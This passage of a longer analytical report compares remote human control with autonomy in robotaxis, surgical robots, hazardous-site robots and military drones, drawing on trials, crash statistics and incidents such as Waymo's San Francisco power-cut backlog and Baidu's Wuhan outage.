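Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help as often. This is cheaper than hiring more agents. The queue in the example above would disappear with about 118 agents instead of 70, or if the cars could drive for about five and a half minutes between questions instead of three.

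The change also leaves more of the judgement to the software at junctions where a mistake could be serious. Whether that is wise depends on how disruptive it is for a car to ask for help. Asking takes a few seconds of an agent's time on a quiet evening, but in a power cut the car also blocks the street for minutes while it waits, possibly with an ambulance behind it. A rule for when to ask that suits an ordinary day can therefore be wrong in an emergency.

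Waymo told the supervisors that it had also trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. It wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can make fewer robotaxis available when the agents are overloaded. That keeps new trips from adding to the queue, although the cars already on the road still need somewhere to stop.

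San Francisco wants state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and exercises to test them. These requirements seem better suited to the problem than another software update, because an update for dark traffic lights won't prevent a backlog caused by something else.

### Stoppages since then

Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Remote advice could not move these cars because their batteries were empty. In November, heavy rain flooded some of the city's streets, cars stopped in junctions, and Waymo paused its service there (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

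The same month, Waymo recalled its cars because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a car that tried to overtake a police patrol deliberately holding back traffic. During a power cut, officers direct traffic at many junctions at once, so the fix for dark signals evidently hadn't dealt with everything that makes a blackout difficult.

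The largest known stoppage outside the United States was in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides, even though the doors opened. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

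A commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their risk-reduction program required, and that other vehicles hit several of them from behind. This fits what customer service told a passenger, which was that a network fault was to blame. But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, when FintecDaily (2026) reported that the company's cars were running again in some outer districts of Wuhan. China had lifted a wider suspension of robotaxi permits in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

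Waymo's agents in San Francisco got too many questions, whereas Baidu's in Wuhan, if the commentary is right, couldn't reach the cars at all. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora all say that their vehicles can pull over by themselves if the connection fails. A draft Chinese national standard, finished in June 2026, would require the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff. On an elevated road with no shoulder, the car might have to keep driving to the next exit.

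## Surgery by remote control and by autonomous robot

Remote operation is routine in surgery, although the surgeon usually sits only a few metres from the patient. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the da Vinci, a robot made by the American company Intuitive, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The da Vinci's instruments move only when the surgeon's hands do. Some researchers are now moving the surgeon much further away, and others are giving part of the work to software.

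### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

At a da Vinci console, the surgeon looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture and holds two controllers. Robot arms beside the patient hold a camera and thin instruments, which enter the body through narrow tubes called trocars. A straight instrument in a trocar can tilt in two directions, twist, and slide in and out, so it has four kinds of movement instead of the six of a free hand. The da Vinci's instruments have a small wrist near the tip that restores the other two. Hand-held instruments pivot at the skin, so the tip goes left when the hand goes right. The da Vinci's software removes this reversal.

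The software measures the surgeon's hand movements, filters out tremor, shrinks what remains, and works out how each joint of the robot must turn:

movement of the tip = s × filtered movement of the hand.

If s is 1/3, a hand movement of 3 cm moves the tip 1 cm. When her hands run out of room, she presses a clutch pedal that disconnects them from the instruments, moves them back to a comfortable position, and reconnects them.

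Filtering works because hand tremor is much faster than deliberate movement, at roughly ten cycles a second. A simple filter with a cut-off at three cycles a second would let through

1 / √(1 + (10/3)²) ≈ 29%

of the tremor, and scaling by a third would leave about 10%. The same filter would delay slow movements by about 50 milliseconds, so the designer has to trade smoothness against delay. Neither filtering nor scaling corrects a deliberate movement in the wrong direction.

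Most da Vinci models convey no sense of touch, so the surgeon judges how hard she is pulling by watching the tissue stretch. This takes practice and can fail with a fine thread. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, can use instruments that measure force and relay it to her hands. Intuitive said in September 2026 that it had received European clearance for this feature (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Even with this feature, she can't feel whether a lump is gritty or an artery is pulsing under the fat, as she could with a fingertip.

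The equipment can also stop working. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder operation on a live pig in which an experimental system stalled for 3.7 minutes of the 32.5-minute robotic phase, and the team had to restart the software. The fault was on the patient's side of the system, so a better network wouldn't have prevented it.

### Operating from another city

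In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a round-trip delay of 155 milliseconds. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* also lists 21 operations between two hospitals in Ontario, reported in 2003, with round-trip delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds. Progress was then slow for about twenty years.

The best evidence on long-distance surgery now comes from the first randomised trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). At five Chinese hospitals, 72 patients agreed to have either the prostate or a kidney tumour removed by robot. They were randomly assigned to a surgeon in the same hospital or one in another city, 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Dedicated lines kept the average round-trip network delay between 20 and 48 milliseconds. Nine patients withdrew, which left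 63 operations.

| | Remote surgeon | Local surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Completed as planned | 32 of 32 | 30 of 31 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Median blood loss | 50 ml | 50 ml |
| Tumour cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| More serious complications | 1 | 0 |

Other equipment crushed a cable before a patient was anaesthetised, causing the only failure. The one complication was a heart attack, which the researchers didn't attribute directly to the surgery. The surgeons rated their own workload lower in the remote group, and no other difference between the groups was statistically clear.

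The trial tested whether remote surgery's success rate was at most ten percentage points lower than local surgery's, a generous margin that allows one extra failure in every ten operations. Even 32 successes in 32 operations are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which operations were remote, and employees of the robot's maker co-wrote the paper. All the surgeons had done more than 500 robotic operations, and the researchers excluded 309 of the 381 patients they screened. The trial therefore shows that experts can operate on selected patients over excellent connections. Naeem Soomro of the Royal College of Surgeons of England similarly warned in The Independent's *How robots are allowing surgeons to safely perform common operations* that the trial doesn't yet show equal safety in routine practice.

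The network also causes only part of the delay. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists an earlier series with the same model of robot, over 3,000 km and a 5G connection. The total delay in that series was about 171 milliseconds, which is below the 200 milliseconds at which medical students performed well on a simulator.

Other hospitals have reported individual operations or short series. On 4 March 2026, Prokar Dasgupta in London removed the prostate of Paul Buxton, a 62-year-old in Gibraltar, about 2,400 km away. Dasgupta used the Toumai, a robot from the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot. Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away* gives the delay between command and movement as 48 milliseconds, while Thubron's *London doctor carries out remote robot surgery on cancer patient* gives 60. Neither figure includes the time the video takes to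 travel back to the surgeon.

In Florida on 25 October, Vipul Patel used the same model to remove the prostate of a 66-year-old man in a hospital 56 km away. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* says this was the first reported operation of its kind between two American hospitals. The research programme had already carried out ten operations between Orlando and Luanda in Angola. Newsbeast's *Χειρουργός αφαίρεσε προστάτη ασθενούς από απόσταση 56 χιλιομέτρων* gives the distance between the two cities as more than 11,000 km. A signal in optical fibre would take at least 110 milliseconds to travel there and back.

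*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports on five operations. Surgeons completed four entirely from the remote console and converted the fifth. One patient had a moderate complication, and none died within 30 days.

### The surgeon at the bedside

A second surgeon was with the patient in Florida, and two urologists in Gibraltar were ready to step in. In the Chinese trial, the operating theatre had a spare console so that a local surgeon could take over the robot. If the robot fails or an artery tears, someone on site may also have to open the abdomen by hand.

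This weakens the main argument for long-distance surgery, which is that it brings operations to places without surgeons. So far it has brought a specialist to hospitals that already had a surgeon able to finish or abandon the operation safely. That still helps a patient in Gibraltar, who would otherwise have had to travel to London or Madrid. A rural hospital with no surgeon would gain much less, because it couldn't safely start a remote operation.

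In the United States, long-distance surgery with the Toumai is experimental. Patel's team worked under an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration, which allows research on a device but doesn't approve it. Intuitive is also being cautious. In July 2025 it let a surgeon in Georgia control a da Vinci 5 with force feedback at a conference in Strasbourg, but only on a tissue model. Its chief executive told the conference that there was "still a long way to go", according to Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive shows off telesurgery capabilities in transatlantic demonstration*. China has gone further, with MicroPort MedBot announcing in 2025 that the Chinese regulator had approved the Toumai for remote surgery. Approval doesn't guarantee patients' trust, though. Wang and colleagues attribute the withdrawals from their trial to doubts about Chinese-made robots and remote surgery,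 and say that most of those patients chose a da Vinci instead.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for surgical robots, which most researchers in the field now use:

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has specified |
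| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans, and carries out the one the surgeon approves |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a doctor |

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a count of 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at level 1, 6% at level 3, and none higher. But *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The disagreement is mostly about whether steadying and scaling a surgeon's movements counts as assistance, and the surgeon controls a robot that does this under either classification.

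A robot can also have a high level of autonomy without doing difficult surgery. The level 3 group includes the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair for transplants, and the TSolution One, which cuts bone for joint replacements. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits during surgery, whereas bowel and fat move and stretch as soon as an instrument touches them.

### Stitching bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the first well-known attempt at autonomous surgery on soft tissue. In 2022 its developers reported that it had joined cut ends of bowel in four live pigs, working through small openings. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* notes that it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. STAR relied on markers on the tissue, a special three-dimensional camera and a planner that engineers had programmed by hand, and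 a person supervised it.

An earlier version of the robot stitched bowel in 2016. In *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, an IEEE Spectrum article, a critic said that surgeons often do this job with staplers, "which can do the whole thing in seconds". The developers replied that they had wanted to prove a robot could work on soft tissue.

### Eight gallbladders

The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, learned from examples instead. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to control a da Vinci during part of a gallbladder removal. Surgeons have to use small clips to close the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, then cut each one between the clips. SRT-H did the clipping and cutting, which the researchers divided into 17 steps.

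According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot learned from recordings of people operating it by hand for about 17 hours on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. The recordings included the arms' movements and the pictures from the main camera and from a camera on each robot wrist. The researchers split the recordings into about 16,000 short sequences and labelled each in words, such as "grab gallbladder". (The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives about 18,000.) In some recordings, the operator deliberately started from a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper and showed how to recover.

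The system has two networks, which communicate in plain language:

1. Every three seconds, the upper network looks at the last five pictures from the main camera. It names the next step, decides whether something needs correcting and, if so, picks a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me".
2. The lower network receives either the step or the correction, together with the current pictures, and produces about two seconds of movement.

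In tests, SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had never seen, without anyone taking control. In one recording, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the upper network redirects it to a single tube. In others, the robot misses the gallbladder or overshoots a tube, and tries again. The upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The lower rate was evidently good enough, because the network checked again three seconds later and could replace a bad instruction before it had much effect.

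SRT-H took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the researchers altered the instruments so that they would not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs. The times are therefore for simulated clipping and cutting. People loaded the clips and changed the tools throughout.

Completing 17 steps in a row in eight out of eight attempts is impressive, but it is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The headline of The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) refers to "a realistic patient", but the organs came from dead animals. Such tests leave out breathing, blood, accidental injury, smoke from burning tissue, and fluid on the lens, according to a Guardian passage quoted in Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are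 Coming*. The researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still performed well. This tested whether the network could cope with a changed image, but there was no bleeding to stop.

### Living animals

Yee and colleagues tested a learned system in live animals in 2026. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. A network trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits. It had to approach the appendix, lift it, bring up the second instrument and cut with an electric current.

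The robot finished the job in three of the four rabbits, moving for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped the robot before it touched anything, because the surgeon had handed over one arm in an awkward position. The surgeon finished that operation by hand, and all four rabbits were well a week later. Three successes in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

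The network had learned how to cut, but the surgeon still placed the instruments and pressed a key to start each phase. The researchers had built software to recognise the phases, but with the camera used that day, it identified the same phase as the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four phases would. In their simulator, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate had reduced the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

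Other experiments in live animals have automated tasks that assist the surgeon. Long and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in simulation to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips, then tested it in a live animal. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot that kept the camera pointed at the instruments while surgeons operated on a live pig. Camera control is a sensible task to automate first, since a badly aimed camera rarely injures anyone unless the surgeon keeps cutting.

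Some striking reports of robotic surgery involve little autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes how a senior surgeon controlled humanoid robots from a console to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The team had to place the clips with hand-held instruments because no clip applier fitted the robots.

*From the operating room to the cloud*, an October 2026 review, still describes the evidence for autonomous surgical tasks as mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from models, removed tissue and animals.

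### What the software doesn't decide

In all these experiments, people decided beforehand to operate and chose which organ to remove. The robots carried out defined steps on anatomy that the camera could see. Clipping the right tube is fairly easy once someone has cleared away the fat and established which tube is which. In gallbladder surgery, surgeons fear mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and cutting it. This happens in roughly three or four operations in 1,000, usually because inflammation has distorted the anatomy and made the wrong tube look right.

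A surgeon who isn't sure can take an X-ray of the ducts, ask a colleague, leave part of the gallbladder behind, or switch to open surgery. Each option means giving up the original plan, which none of the 17 steps SRT-H learned covers. Unexpected bleeding also calls for judgement, because a clip placed blindly into a pool of blood can close the wrong vessel. In cancer surgery, the surgeon must also decide how much to remove. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), which proposes a robot for kidney tumours, counts only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a solid tumour-like mass. One used pig tongues and treated the tumours as having no thickness.

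The case for surgeon control is therefore strongest for recognising that an operation has departed from its plan, and weaker for repeated steps such as placing the fifth clip. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* argues that results depend heavily on the individual surgeon's skill even with a robot. STAR's regular stitches suggest that software could reduce this variation between surgeons. But consistency is only a benefit if the software is right, because software that misreads a rare arrangement of arteries may do so in every hospital that installs it.

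Another argument for autonomy is that software running beside the patient doesn't need a link to a distant surgeon. This is little advantage when the round-trip network delay is 20 to 48 milliseconds. The advantage would be much larger on a ship or in a war zone, where the link may be slow or an enemy may jam it, but these places are also the least likely to have a surgeon who can take over. The need for a backup surgeon limits how much autonomy can improve access, as it does for long-distance surgery, unless the robot can handle its own emergencies or the patient would otherwise get no operation.

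### Supervision and consent

*From the operating room to the cloud* predicts that as software takes on more steps, remote surgeons will probably change from operators into supervisors who step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in soon enough is hard in surgery. In the rabbits, the current flowed for only three to five seconds per operation, and a supervisor who saw the blades close on the wrong tissue would probably react after the damage had begun. It makes more sense to put her in the loop before each clip, cut or burn, and on the loop for movements she can reverse. Yee and colleagues did part of this by letting the current flow only if an operator had enabled it.

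Lack of practice is a particular problem for surgeons who supervise robots, because trainees learn to deal with a torn artery partly by doing hundreds of uneventful operations. If robots take those over, hospitals will have to train surgeons some other way.

Patients can't supervise an operation while under anaesthetic, so they can only control what they agree to beforehand. For a long-distance operation, they need to know who will control the robot, who will be in the room with them, and whether the person in the room can finish the operation alone. For an autonomous one, they also need to know which steps the software will do, how often surgeons have had to take over from it, and whether that record comes from operations on people or on pigs. The phrase "robotic surgery" on a consent form doesn't provide this information, because it covers both a da Vinci robot that copies a surgeon's hand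 movements and a machine that chooses where to cut.

### A fair comparison

*EndoRSI* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison of autonomous and remote control. It sent a flexible robot through windpipes from pigs, with seven attempts per windpipe under autonomous control, seven under an experienced operator and seven under a novice. Every method was tested on the same windpipes, so differences between windpipes couldn't favour one method. But there was only one operator at each level of experience, so the test can't separate the effect of remote control from one person's skill.

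A fair trial in patients would use the same model of robot throughout and randomly assign each patient to a surgeon in the room, a remote surgeon, or software supervised by a surgeon. It would need many surgeons of ordinary ability, because a robot that performs worse than the best surgeons may still perform better than the surgeon most patients get. The work tested should include exposing the anatomy, and the trial should include difficult patients. If a surgeon takes over from the software, the result should still count towards the autonomous group, or that group's results will reflect only the easy cases. Assessors who don't know which method was used should judge the injuries, repeat operations and, for cancer, whether any tumour remained.

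If surgeons injure the bile duct in 4 of every 1,000 operations and a robot would halve that rate, such a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could start by measuring more common outcomes, such as blood loss or the number of takeovers, in a few hundred patients. That would show whether the robot is good enough to keep testing, but not whether it prevents bile duct injuries, which patients have most reason to fear.

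## Whether remote operation or autonomy is safer

A fair surgical trial would count every injury, whether the surgeon, the software or the network caused it. The same accounting works for any robot:

total risk = machine errors + human errors + failures of the link or handover + exposure of people on site.

Each term is the chance of a harm multiplied by how serious it is. Exposure means the danger of simply being at the site, such as from radiation, a falling roof or passing traffic. Each form of control reduces some of these risks and increases others.

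| Form | Machine errors | Human errors | Link or handover | Workers on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on site, no robot | None | Her own, with all her senses | None | Fully exposed |
| Remote operation | Few | More, because she sees and feels less | The whole job depends on the link | Mostly out of danger |
| Shared control | Wrong guesses about her aim | Fewer slips of the hand | As above | Mostly out of danger |
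| Remote assistance | Most mistakes in movement | Wrong answers | Queues and lost connections | Mostly out of danger |
| Supervised autonomy | Most mistakes | Missed faults, needless interventions | Late takeovers | Mostly out of danger |
| Full autonomy | All mistakes made during the work | Only those made beforehand | None | Mostly out of danger |

The last column covers only workers. Moving a surgeon or driver elsewhere doesn't protect patients or pedestrians, because they are still near the machine.

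### Safer than what?

Suppose that workers inspect a mine's tunnels on foot, and that 10,000 inspections lead to 12 serious injuries, 10 from rockfalls and gas and 2 from inspectors' mistakes. With remotely flown drones there might be 6 injuries: 3 from operators' mistakes, 2 from lost signals and 1 from sending people in to recover stranded drones. With autonomous drones there might be 5, of which 4 come from software errors and 1 from recovery.

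These figures are invented, but they show how much the autonomous drone's benefit depends on what it replaces. It prevents 7 injuries compared with sending people in, but only 1 compared with the remotely flown drone. If the software caused 6 injuries instead of 4, the autonomous drone would still be far safer than sending people in, but worse than remote control. The right baseline is therefore whatever the mine would do without the new system, which could be not inspecting the tunnel at all.

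### Two forecasts from people with robots to sell

Erik Nieves runs Plus One Robotics, which makes warehouse robots that call a remote person when they can't work out how to pick up a parcel. He expects each robot to need less and less supervision but doesn't expect the need to disappear. For example, a robot that handles 1,000 parcels an hour and needs help with one in 200 makes five requests an hour. If each request takes ten seconds to answer, one fully occupied person can serve 72 robots. If the robots improve and need help with only one parcel in 2,000, the same person can serve 720. But shippers keep introducing new packaging, so the requests never quite stop. If the company has ten times as many robots by then, it needs as many people as before.

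Plus One also surveyed the public, and 57.5% of the respondents who were uneasy about robots doing some tasks said that having a person monitor the robot would help. The company sells robots monitored by people, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The survey also measured whether monitoring reassures people, which is different from whether it makes robots safer. Uber's test car had someone in the driver's seat when it hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

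Nikita Rudin (2026) makes the opposing case in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*. He argues that remote operation doesn't scale as a way of teaching robots, because a person has to produce every demonstration. He estimates that the resulting datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train language and vision models. Each new door handle or shelf layout requires more demonstrations, and operators who can't feel what they touch move hesitantly, which the robots then learn to copy. A company can spend years hiring operators without getting closer to a robot that works on its own. Rudin calls a system that always needs fresh human input "essentially just a labor system". He prefers to have robots learn by trial and error in simulation.

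Rudin heads Flexion, which sells software trained this way. A caption in his article describes a Flexion robot as "trained in part with teleoperation", and he accepts that remote operation is a reasonable start for narrow, repetitive work. His remedy also has a weakness, because simulators still model contact and friction poorly. Physical Intelligence's robots, trained largely on remote operators' recordings, have followed instructions in kitchens where they had not been trained, which casts doubt on the claim that every variation needs its own demonstration.

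Rudin and Nieves are partly talking about different jobs. Rudin criticizes the use of operators to produce training data, while Nieves defends the use of helpers to rescue robots at work. A company could stop using those operators and still need the helpers. Rudin proposes a useful test: ask companies for data showing that they depend less on people over time. But neither forecast is really about safety, because such data wouldn't count the mistakes robots make without requesting help.

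### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless cars provide the best safety data, because Waymo publishes its mileage and American law requires it to report crashes. Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). It compares 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same places. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, then made a comparison covering about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They have submitted it to a journal, but it hasn't yet passed peer review.

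| Study | Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Airbag crashes between vehicles at junctions | 91% | 76–98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | All crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes causing injury | 81% | 68–89% |

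Kusano and colleagues also found fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no clear increase in any of 11 crash types. Suspected serious injuries fell by 85% overall, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The hardest part of such a comparison is deciding which crashes to count. Waymo had to report contact so slight that no ordinary driver would have called the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and kept only those a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been higher than the human rate.

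However, Waymo's crash rate would still be lower than the human rate even if the researchers had misjudged many incidents. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The difference would disappear only if 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers excluded should have been counted. Across all companies, the records mention police involvement in 16% of the excluded incidents. If that share holds for Waymo and all of those incidents should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

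Averages over several cities can also mislead if the cars and the people split their miles differently among those cities. Waymo covered more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash more per mile than in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the estimated reduction in crash rate only slightly, from 68% to about 67%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

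### What the crash figures leave out

The companies themselves write the incident descriptions. Doyeon Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of federal reports. Of the crashes whose reports listed a police agency in a separate field, the model classified 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. In 26 cases the point of contact showed that the automated car had run into something, but the model reached that conclusion from the company's description in only seven.

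Empty cars also improve the injury figures. In the reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Leaving out empty cars closed about 42% of that gap. Empty cars do put fewer people at risk, but their trips also carry no passengers.

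Jang's preprint also offers some support for Waymo. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two happen equally often. Calculating this ratio doesn't require mileage figures, so errors in mileage can't explain it. However, hard braking could exaggerate the driverless cars' advantage by causing people to run into them.

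Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare the death rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need about a billion miles for that comparison. By June 2026 Waymo had reached 271.3 million, with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles against its benchmark of 0.21. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance, at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, one of them after June, and says the Waymo cars didn't appear to be at fault. Two or three more deaths would change the comparison.

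The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. The usual benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, which is fair if the car replaces an average driver. If it replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car, the gain could be smaller. Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

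The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers. Andrew Miller, who writes the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the claim wrong. Waymo has had too few serious crashes to give a reliable rate, but for-hire drivers are the right comparison if robotaxis would replace them. David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects more broadly that even if the cars prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. That is a reason to question how a city spends its money, but it doesn't affect the crash comparison.

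More importantly for the choice between remote operation and autonomy, Waymo's cars get remote assistance from people, as Teoh and colleagues note. The studies therefore compare human drivers with a combination of software and remote agents, and can't show how much the software or the agents contributed. Agents may have prevented crashes by directing cars away from hazards, or created risks, as one did by misidentifying a school bus in Austin. Waymo could help separate their effects by publishing how many crashes and traffic violations occurred within a minute of an agent's answer.

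Crash counts also omit the harm a stationary car can do, such as delaying the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during San Francisco's power cut.

Waymo's results also don't carry over to other software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. No company has driven a fleet remotely over anything close to Waymo's distance, so nobody can yet say how remote driving would compare.

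### Dangerous places

The main benefit of remote operation in hazardous work is that it keeps people out of danger. The British Army began using a remotely controlled robot called Wheelbarrow for bomb disposal in Northern Ireland in 1972, and over 400 have reportedly been destroyed on the job. Operators may have been clumsier with the robot than by hand, but a mistake usually destroyed a robot rather than harming a person. This protection ends when the robot can't reach the device or take it apart, because someone in a heavy protective suit then has to walk up to the bomb.

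Nuclear sites are similar. Concrete walls that hold back radiation also block radio, so robots inside often trail a cable. In October 2011 a robot called Quince was lost in a reactor building at Fukushima after its cable failed and cut off all contact, but nobody was hurt. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, points out that autonomy can also keep people out of such areas, but makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict. Where remote operation has already removed the workers, autonomy is justified only if it makes fewer mistakes, works faster or can cope with a lost connection.

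Remote control at short range can leave the operator in danger. Many American coal miners run cutting machines with a hand-held controller while standing a few metres away. Between 1984 and 2014, these machines killed more than 30 miners by crushing or striking them, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. In 2015 the agency required sensors that stop the machine when someone is too close. The stop is automatic because operators did not have time to save themselves and often could not see the danger.

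Driverless machines create new hazards when they share a site with people. At an iron-ore mine in Western Australia in 2014, an autonomous haul truck turned across the path of a water truck whose driver didn't know which way it would turn, and the two collided. Reducing people's exposure to danger at such a site means keeping them away from the machines as well as the rock.

The workshop report also describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines so that people don't have to. Satellite positioning isn't available there, and a drone that loses its signal has to retrace its route and land by itself without hitting anything or, at worst, setting off an explosion.

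### When an enemy attacks the link

In war, the enemy tries to cut the signal between a drone and its operator, whereas in most other work signals are lost by accident. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, which stops the operator's commands and the drone's pictures from getting through. The signal is often most at risk during the final approach, because the drone is far from its operator, close to the enemy's equipment and low enough for hills or buildings to get in the way.

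Both sides in the war in Ukraine have responded with drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio noise can't affect. This keeps a person in control, but the fibre can snag and limits the range. Alternatively, the operator can choose a target while the radio link still works, and software can follow it for the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Such estimates rely heavily on information from people who build or use the drones.

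They also measure military success, and a drone that hits its target more often isn't necessarily safer for people nearby. It may do less accidental damage than a jammed drone that crashes at random. But if a civilian runs into view or a soldier tries to surrender after the link is lost, the operator who chose the target can't call off the attack.

Jamming therefore pushes armies towards autonomy whether or not the software's judgement is good enough, and better evidence about safety wouldn't change that. Drones that need a link only until the target is in sight have an advantage over drones that need one throughout the attack. If jamming reaches further, armies will have reason to hand control to the software earlier, and eventually to let it pick the target.

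### Which tasks favour which

No form of control is safest for every job. The balance depends mainly on five features of the task.

| Feature | A remote person is the better choice when | Software is the better choice when |
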